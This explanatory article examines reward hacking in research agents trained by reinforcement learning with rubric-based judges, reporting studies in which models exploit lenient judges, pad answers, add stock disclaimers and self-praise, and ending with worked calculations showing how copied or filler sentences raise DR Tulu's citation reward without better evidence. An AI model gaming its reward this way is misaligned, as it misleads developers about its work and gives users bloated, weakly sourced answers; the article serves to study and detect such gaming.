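# Reward hacking in research agents trained by reinforcement learning: citation stuffing and length padding

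## Research agents and the scores they are trained on

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and writes a long answer with citations. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that plan an investigation on their own, search again as new evidence turns up, and finish with either a short answer to an objective question or a cited report on an open-ended one. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents, usually called "deep research", and academic groups have built open versions whose training anyone can inspect.

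Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes whatever led to the high scores more likely. For a long report, the score often comes from a second language model, which grades the report against a list of criteria called a rubric. The score is only a proxy for quality, so an agent can raise it without improving the report, by including citations that add no support (citation stuffing) or text that makes the answer no more useful (length padding). Both are forms of reward hacking, and they are hard to spot because good reports also tend to be long and well cited.

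### One question from search to report

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research agent of this kind. At each step, the model picks one of four actions (think, call a tool, cite, or answer) and writes its content. That text and anything a tool returns are added to a running record, which the model reads before the next step. The loop stops when the model writes its answer. The agent can search the web, open a page in a browser, and search paragraphs of scientific papers, with a limit of ten tool calls per attempt. A complete attempt, including the searches and the final report, is called a rollout.

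In one of their published examples, the agent is asked how narrow and broad approaches to corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address. Companies use CSR reports to describe their social and environmental conduct. The agent first wrote a plan to find definitions of the two terms, find out who reads each kind of report, and compare well-known reporting standards. Then it ran a web search in nearly the same words as the question. The first result was an article on mandatory CSR reporting. According to its snippet, the choice between narrow and broad depends, among other things, on normative views about scope and audience.

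The agent marked that snippet as relevant and noted what was still missing. Its second search was for AA1000, a standard for engaging with stakeholders. Later results compared two reporting standards, GRI, which has a wide audience, and SASB, which is aimed mainly at investors. Before writing, the agent recorded that it had found no paper explicitly defining the two terms, but judged its sources sufficient.

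The finished report opens with a short answer, then covers the narrow approach, the broad approach and the standards in turn. Tags around individual claims identify the snippets cited for them. The published part of the report cites the snippet about normative views three times, once for the claim that a broad approach targets a broader audience. The snippet comes close to implying that claim but does not state it. The mismatch is small and does not prove a trained habit, but counting citations alone would not reveal it.

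### Why a long report has no answer key

Some research questions are easy to mark. *DR Tulu* includes one, from a test of short factual answers, about which two scientists first isolated the bacterium *Azotobacter salinestris* from saline soils. A program can compare the agent's answer with the correct one, Page and Shivprasad. Li and colleagues describe the usual rewards for such questions as exact match, which checks whether the two answers are the same, or F1, which measures how much their words overlap. These rewards take little compute and give the same result every time.

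The CSR question has no such key, and two good reports on it might have almost no sentences in common. Shao and colleagues say rewards for this kind of work are hard to define because the question leaves much of what makes a good answer unstated, and because checking an answer often requires current information that isn't in the marking model's memory.

Agents trained mainly on short questions have so far done poorly at writing reports. On four benchmarks of long answers, two such agents, Search-R1 and ASearcher, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 points out of 100, against 65.6 for DR Tulu. The comparison is imperfect because the agents start from different models and one benchmark gives credit for citations, which the other two agents did not produce. Shao and colleagues ran a better test by removing the long-form examples from the first stage of DR Tulu's training, in which the model imitates worked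 examples. Scores fell substantially on every long-form benchmark.

Schools have had the same trouble with essays, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the remedy, the rubric, to educational measurement. For language models, they define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They say rubrics were used mainly for evaluation up to 2023. Then reinforcement learning on checkable answers worked well in mathematics and coding, which made the lack of anything similar for open-ended tasks more obvious, and rubrics began to be used in training.

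*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the rubric itself as the reward. For each question in medicine or science, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the judge, which decides how well an answer meets the criteria. The method was partly a response to an older form of reward hacking, in which reward models trained on human preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Exact match is the simplest case of rubric rewards, a rubric with one criterion.

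On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. But GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in that evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that particular judge scores highly. The smaller 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way, because that test is multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. None of these models searched the web, so their results concern rubric rewards in general and apply to research agents only by analogy.

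### The rubric score

The basic score is a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight, wₖ, and the judge gives the report a mark on it, mₖ. In the version that Shao and colleagues use, the mark is 0, 0.5 or 1, and:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) ÷ (the sum of the positive weights)

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. This weight lowers the numerator of the score if the report has the fault, but never counts toward the denominator. An invented four-criterion rubric for the CSR question shows the arithmetic.

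| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the two approaches differ in what a company discloses | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Names the stakeholders that each approach addresses | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Illustrates the difference with a reporting standard | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Confuses GRI with SASB | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The points add up to 8.5 and the positive weights to 10, so the score is 0.85. If the report had confused the two standards, it would have lost two points and scored 0.65. A report that made that mistake and earned no positive points would score −0.2. Implementations differ in how they treat negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes nearly the same rule for HealthBench, with points between −10 and +10, but raises any negative result to zero. Shao and colleagues let negative scores stand, which is how ASearcher averaged −13.0 on HealthBench.

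The score can be calculated in other ways. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") with a weight of 0.9, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the error. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. This worked best overall, but it makes it harder to see where a score came from. DR Tulu's training adds smaller rewards for correct format, searching and citations, with a separate formula for the citation reward.

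The basic formula does not include length or the number of citations, so a report twice as long with the same four marks gets the same 0.85. Extra text and sources can raise the score only by changing a mark. This may happen because the report got better, because the judge made a mistake, or because the rubric left something out.

### How the score changes the model

The training method uses the score to update the model, called the policy in this setting. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes a table of 19 rubric-guided methods, nine of which, including DR Tulu, use GRPO or an extension of it.

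GRPO starts by having the policy attempt the same question several times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16, and Shao and colleagues 8, since every rollout of a research agent involves real searches. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. After scoring the whole group, the method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the rollout's advantage:

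Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and r stands for all the scores in the group.

If four reports score 0.85, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.45, the average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the text of the first report more likely and that of the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect on the update. Every word the model wrote in a rollout, including its plans and search queries, gets that rollout's advantage. The advantage does not apply to the web pages it read. *CriticSearch* (2025), which applies GRPO to a search agent, and DR Tulu both mask out the text that the search engine returned.

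Two more terms keep the updates small. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any word, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Older methods in the same family trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this saves the memory the second network would need.

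Training therefore reinforces a report when it scores higher on the rubric than the other reports sampled for the same prompt. The rubric score is the only measure of quality in this calculation, so a habit that reliably earns higher scores than the others can become entrenched, regardless of what a reader would think of it.

### Proxy scores and reward hacking

The proxy score is the score that training optimizes. Developers want reports that are accurate, useful and honestly sourced, but nobody can measure that directly at the scale of a training run. The best available check is a reference score from stronger or independent judges not used in training. The two scores can diverge. Shao and colleagues found that training reward and benchmark results usually rose together within a single run, but the run with the highest reward did not necessarily have the best benchmark results. They suspect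 a mismatch between the training and benchmark setups, including hacks that exploit the training judge's preferences.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking, in their words, is when optimizing an imperfect proxy "leads to poor performance according to the true reward function". They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

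J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the average reward a policy earns. Moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. Suppose the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two, so this reward is a hackable proxy. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, depending on what else the reward covers.

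Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Almost any realistic rubric fails that standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the condition is too restrictive to usefully separate good proxies from bad ones. On this view, a workable definition needs a reasonable proxy to start from and a threshold below which true reward counts as low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability alone does not determine whether the policy produced by training is harmful or beneficial. It is easy to show that a research agent's rubric could reward a worse report, but much harder to show that the agent learned to exploit this during training and kept doing so.

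The best-known evidence that optimization does find such tricks predates rubric rewards. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled pairs of answers, they trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then they optimized language models against the proxies while watching the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted:

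gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and further training past that point lowers it. Training the proxy on more data reduced this decline. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given d, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

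*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Scoring by a judge with a rubric differs from both, so the earlier curve can't be used to predict the point at which a research agent would start to get worse. The rise and fall is still a good reason to track a second score alongside the first.

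Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is more useful for research agents if it is widened slightly to cover any rise in the proxy score while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Cases where quality stays flat matter because much of the suspected gaming adds material that is useless but not harmful.

### Citation stuffing and length padding

Citation stuffing means adding citations that raise the score without better supporting the report's claims. Suppose a report on the CSR question states that some companies disclose only what securities law requires, and cites a legal paper that confirms it. A second version adds four sources to the same sentence: a consultancy's home page, two news stories about one firm's annual report, and a blog post quoting the paper. If the rubric gives credit for citing several sources for main claims, the second version scores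 higher, but the added sources give readers no more reason to believe the sentence.

An agent can also exploit a citation reward without adding more citations. Shao and colleagues give an example of reward hacking in which an agent copies retrieved text word for word to maximize its citation precision, a measure of whether the cited sources fit the claims. The citations then match perfectly, but the agent has not synthesized any of the evidence.

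Length padding means adding text that raises the score but does not make the answer more useful. Say the first version of the CSR report answers the question in 400 words. The second takes 1,200 because it adds a history of corporate responsibility, a section on future trends and a conclusion that repeats the opening. The history includes one sentence about regulators' growing interest, and the judge ticks a criterion about the regulatory setting, even though that sentence doesn't help anyone tell the two approaches apart. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list verbosity among the surface features that models exploit because producing them is easier than doing the task better.

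Length and citation counts alone cannot show whether a report is padded or stuffed with citations. The four extra sources would have strengthened the support if they had been independent studies confirming the claim, and many readers would have wanted the extra 800 words if they had explained which companies must report what. A longer or better-sourced report is not a hack if its quality, measured independently of the score, rises with the score.

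Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 points on a benchmark of scientific questions. It also raised citation recall, which measures whether claims that need support have it, by 20.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the benchmark, whereas GPT-4.1-mini graded answers during training, so the gain is more than a quirk of one model's grading. This suggests that the agent learned to cite better. But the check is only partly independent, because the benchmark measures much the same properties of a citation as the training reward did, and a trick that misled both judges would go undetected.

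## Two ways a score parts from quality: judge errors and missing criteria

A rubric score can rise for two reasons even when the answers do not improve. The judge may wrongly give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may mark every criterion correctly while the answers get worse in a way that no criterion covers. The four-criterion rubric for the CSR question illustrates both. A report that names only half the stakeholders deserves half marks for them and a total of 0.85, but a judge that mistakenly gives full marks raises the total to 1.0. The rubric also has no criterion about repetition, so even a perfect judge would still give the report 0.85 if it made each of its points three times.

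A better judge would correct the stakeholder mark but not the repetition, so anyone repairing a reward needs to know which problem they have. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their models answer medical and science questions from memory, without searching the web, so the results concern rubric training in general and apply to research agents only to the extent that the rewards are alike.

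### Four runs and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and since all the weights were positive, the score was the share of the total weight that the answer earned.

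For each subject, they trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the rest of the training the same. The strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers often settle for weaker ones.

A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference score. The panel had no influence on training. It graded the same answers as the training judge, using the same rubrics and instructions, so a gap between the two scores must come from the judging.

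Before the training judges were chosen, several candidates were compared with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its mistakes were mostly generous, the kind a model can learn to exploit for reward. In science, it gave credit that the panel denied on 19.8% of all criteria and denied credit that the panel gave on only 4.4%.

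### The exploitation rate

During training, a model may be getting better and exploiting the judge at the same time, and the total score mixes the two. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at credit that the model had recently gained. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge gives credit for it now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. A new credit counts as incorrect if all three panel members reject it. Then:

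exploitation rate = (weight of the incorrect new credits) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

Here is an invented example with four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, 25 steps earlier | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | unmet | met | 3 | new, correct |
| B | 3 | unmet | met | 0 | new, incorrect |
| C | 2 | unmet | met | 1 | new, disputed |
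| D | 4 | met | met | 0 | not new |

The new credits have a total weight of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, and only B, with a weight of 3, is incorrect, so the rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. C does not count as incorrect because only two of the three panel members reject it, and the rule requires all three. D is also a mistake, but the rate excludes it because it is an old one.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on versions of the model twice and more than four times as large, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

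These percentages cover only newly gained credit, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of all the credit was false or that the answers were worse than before training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model learned something useful early on, but by the end most of its new credit was unearned.

Part of the rise could also come from how the rate is calculated. A criterion that loses credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next counts as new again, so when real progress slows, borderline cases make up more of the new credits. The rate stayed level under the strong judge, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, although those runs also kept improving for longer. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the difference between configurations could be chance.

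HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, played no part in the training, so it provides an independent check. GPT-4.1 did the grading. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then declined to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say that it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list work out to 19%.) The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and roughly levelled off, ending at 0.316. So the weak judge's model did get worse after its peak, though it stayed well above its starting point.

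### The same pattern with other models and judges

A second experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge found a sharper decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) test hiding some of the criteria at each training step, but they first trained Qwen3 models without hiding any. They graded the answers with both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On difficult HealthBench questions, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The two papers share an author and use the same rubric collection, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the trained models and the reference judge are different.

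Yang and colleagues also argue that the shapes of such curves are more informative than the size of the gap between them. The gap might exist only because Claude is stricter than GPT-4o-mini. But a constant difference in strictness would move one curve up or down without changing its shape, so it could not make Claude's score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not cover a reference judge whose mistakes change as the answers change.

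Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. An answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, received a bonus of 0.5 on top of the judge's ordinary score, which served as the reference. They tested four features on two kinds of task, and in six of the eight settings the score with the bonus rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, against 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the model before training.

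In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it hardly ever tried the rewarded behavior in that kind of task. In the six settings where the model did exploit the bonus, it tended to do so sooner if the rewarded feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. On the instruction-following task, models began to exploit a bonus for certain words around step 116, but one for self-praise only around step 478. Six runs are not many, but if the pattern holds more widely, research agents would tend to exploit citations and length sooner, because these are also correlated with good answers.

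### How judges come to give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their four main runs in which the judge gave credit incorrectly. They used GPT-5.4 to write one sentence explaining each error and a smaller model to sort the explanations into categories. Nearly all the errors were of three kinds, roughly equal in number.

One of the medical criteria shows how judge errors and missing criteria differ. It requires the answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cells do during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The faulty answers below are invented.

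- **Partial compound (36.0%).** The answer says that plasma increases more than red cells but leaves out the dilution. The judge gives full credit for half of the requirement.
- **Implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer says that a low concentration of red cells is normal in pregnancy. A reader who knows the subject could work out why, and the judge gives credit as if the answer had explained it.
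- **Imprecise verification (29.4%).** The answer says that a pregnant woman has more blood than usual. This is on the right topic, but it is a different claim from the one in the criterion.

The first kind of mistake occurred even though the judge's instructions required every part of a criterion to be met for credit, except for lists of examples. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in rubric marking itself rather than in the weaknesses of a particular model. That reading is tentative, because a model sorted the mistakes, and broad categories can make two judges look more alike than they are.

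An answer can cause any of these mistakes just by coming near the required content, without saying anything false. *MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on adapting rubrics during training, uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for credit given when the required content is missing. It points out that the damage comes from GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. If a vague answer gets the same credit as a specific one, the two have the same advantage on that criterion, so training doesn't favor the specific answer. If the vague one also picks up a point elsewhere, training reinforces it over the better answer.

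### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model trained with the strong judge, where judge errors should matter least. They compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the base model, the same model before training. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

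With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. These are the same three judges looking at the same answers, so weak judging is a poor explanation for the reversal. The judges working without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
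| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The base model also won overall in the other three runs. Using a better judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. The science model trained with the better judge came closest to a draw, but it still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the base model.

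The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria as presence-based or absence-based. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and an absence-based criterion by leaving something out, such as an invented claim. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria for specific facts alone carried almost half of the total weight.

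This imbalance is hard to avoid. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but cannot list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or irrelevant. Changing the sign of the weights would not help, since a criterion such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" already has a positive weight and still checks that something is absent.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet those criteria with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. These changes are consistent with the model learning to add whatever might meet a criterion, but the evidence is only correlational, because Mahmoud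 and colleagues did not train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training the same base model with a different judge. Scores on presence-based criteria rose 15.0 points, while scores on absence-based criteria fell 3.2. In comparisons without a rubric, the trained model beat the base model on only 3.1% of medical questions, and its answers averaged 9,195 characters, compared with 2,432 for the base model.

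### How far to trust the verdicts without a rubric

Both papers used the same instructions for judging without a rubric, and these instructions can penalize longer answers. The judge must pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Factual correctness is also scored by the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer three times as long would therefore lose marks even if each of its claims were just as likely to be true. There is some sign of this in the data. For a given question, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but meeting more of these criteria had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were incorrect.

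One of Ryu and colleagues' alternative rewards produced a model that beat the base model on 20.7% of medical questions. When they tried a second set of instructions, the same model won on 88.6%. They did not test the standard rubric reward this way, so their results don't show whether its 3.1% would also have changed. The exact percentages in both papers should be read as results under one particular idea of a good answer, in which padding and mistakes count heavily against it.

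Some of the damage is obvious without a judge. Ryu and colleagues print an answer that the model trained on the standard reward gave to someone asking whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine might help. The model gives a reasonable reply, wishes the reader well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a note on emergencies and signs off again, explains allergies and coughing a second time and signs off a third time. Finally, it starts another guide to medication, which breaks off mid-sentence. In all, it recommends the antihistamine cetirizine in four separate lists. This repetition would be hard to count as an improvement under any instructions.

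### Is a panel of language models a fair reference?

The whole experiment depends on the panel of language models. If they share the same mistakes, the exploitation rate could reflect disagreement between models instead of false credit. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' grades with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as pass or fail. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on passes and on fails, so a grader cannot score well by passing everything. A perfect grader would score 100.

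| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Experts also disagree with each other, so a score of 80 may be better than it sounds. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians' agreement on that benchmark ranges from 57 to 73 on the same scale, depending on the theme. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, reports agreement of about 76 between two physicians. The rubrics differ, so these figures do not show that the panel is better than a doctor, but they suggest that a much higher score would be hard to reach with medical criteria of this kind.

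Graders can agree much more closely when criteria are more concrete. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers checked spreadsheets and presentations made by AI agents and agreed on 92.1% of 2,464 criteria. Criteria that specific would make a rubric for research reports easier to check against human judgment.

The expert comparison supports the ranking of the two judges, but it also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. The strong judge agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so some of the 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits that the panel rejects may be deserved. Some exploitation probably remains with a strong judge, as the paper concludes, but the rejection rate does not measure how much.

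Requiring all three panel members to agree does not settle the matter either. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because of this rule, which would be safe if the three made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly:

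effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the judges' mistakes. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. The correlation may differ for marking rubrics, but in the expert comparison above the unanimous panel did no better than its individual members.

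The evidence against the weak judge is still fairly strong. It agreed less with the experts than the strong judge did, its exploitation rate rose while the strong judge's stayed level under the same panel, and the model trained with it scored lower on HealthBench after training. The finding about missing criteria has less human support, because the experts marked individual criteria on answers from older GPT-4 models, and the paper reports no human check of the ratings made without a rubric.

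### A warning signal without an outside judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the model being trained. This signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, compares how the model writes with and without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the model found those same answers with the rubric in view and with only the question in view. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token, a token being a word or part of a word:

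gap = (log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric)

Suppose the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.5. If training raises the first to −1.1 and doesn't change the second, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The model has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if given the rubric. If it is learning tricks that only the weak judge rewards, the gap should stop shrinking.

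Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not reveal the change under the weak judge.

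The comparison would not be valid if the answers written with the rubric were getting worse. This was most likely in the two runs with the weak judge, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Length does not explain the result either, because answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The practical benefit was modest. Across three model sizes, using the gap to decide when to stop gave a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best possible stopping point, while using the training score gave one between 0.45% and 1.81% below. The gap would be more useful in a run with a steeper decline, like the one Yang and colleagues saw in science.

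It also cannot detect a missing criterion. The gap measures how close the model has come to writing as if it had the rubric, so a fault that the rubric leaves out doesn't affect the measured progress. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, but the resulting model's answers lost to the base model's on 78.4% of questions.

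## How a citation reward can rise without better evidence

Developers who write a rubric before the search begins cannot know which pages an agent will cite, but they can add a separate reward that compares each citation with the text the agent retrieved. Shao and colleagues used one to train DR Tulu and published the formula, so anyone can work out by hand what raises the reward. It rises with better sourcing, but also with several changes that leave a report's evidence as weak as before. Most of these changes raise the reward even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the reward lacks criteria that would exclude them.

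### The formula

DR Tulu's citation tags refer to snippets by ID. The scoring process first splits the report into claims and records which IDs, if any, each claim cites. A judge then gives each claim two scores.

The recall mark, r, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The precision mark, p, is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if not. A claim without a citation gets p = 1 automatically. The two marks combine into an F1 score, which is 0 if both marks are 0 and otherwise:

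f = 2rp ÷ (r + p)

| Claim | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites text that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites text that partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cites text on the right topic that does not support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites nothing but needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites nothing and needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward averages f over all the claims. It also includes the share of cited IDs that belong to snippets the agent really retrieved, counting each ID once however often the report uses it:

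citation reward = 0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × (share of valid IDs)

A report with no citations gets 0 for the second part, so it can earn 0.6 at most.

The precision mark has little effect on the F1 score. If recall is 0, the F1 score is 0 whatever the precision. Text that supports a claim must also be relevant to it, so precision can change the score only if the judge gives contradictory marks. In practice, the F1 score is a recall score that gives 0.67 instead of 0.5 for partial support.

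DR Tulu's training also included two simpler rewards. The format reward gives 0.5 for putting the answer in the right tags, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one search query. The search reward is the number of valid queries divided by three, capped at 1. Neither depends on content, so a single citation tag with an invented ID would earn the 0.3. The published search rule does not require the three queries to differ or the agent to use the results.

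Both rewards have a ceiling, though, which limits the harm. Shao and colleagues report that the format reward reached 1.0 early in training and contributed little after that. This is expected with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and so cancels any bonus that every rollout in the group receives. These rewards can teach a model to search and cite, but they can't keep pushing it to add more citations.

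### Ten more sentences, no better evidence

The following numbers are calculations from the formula. They show what the reward would favor, not what DR Tulu learned to do.

Suppose a report on corporate social responsibility makes ten claims, each citing a different snippet. All ten IDs are valid, but only four of the snippets support their claims. The other six are only on the right topic. The average f is 0.4, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

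Now the agent adds ten sentences copied word for word from its snippets, each with the correct ID. A snippet supports any sentence copied from it, so every new sentence gets f = 1. The average rises to 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 and the reward to 0.82. The six bad claims and their useless citations are still there.

Uncited filler would raise the reward just as well. Suppose the ten new sentences are remarks like "Companies approach reporting in different ways." A judge would probably rate them as needing no source, so each would get r = 1, p = 1 and f = 1, the same as a properly sourced finding.

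| Version of the report | Claims | Average f | Valid IDs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.64 |
| Ten copied sentences added | 20 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Ten filler sentences added | 20 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.82 |
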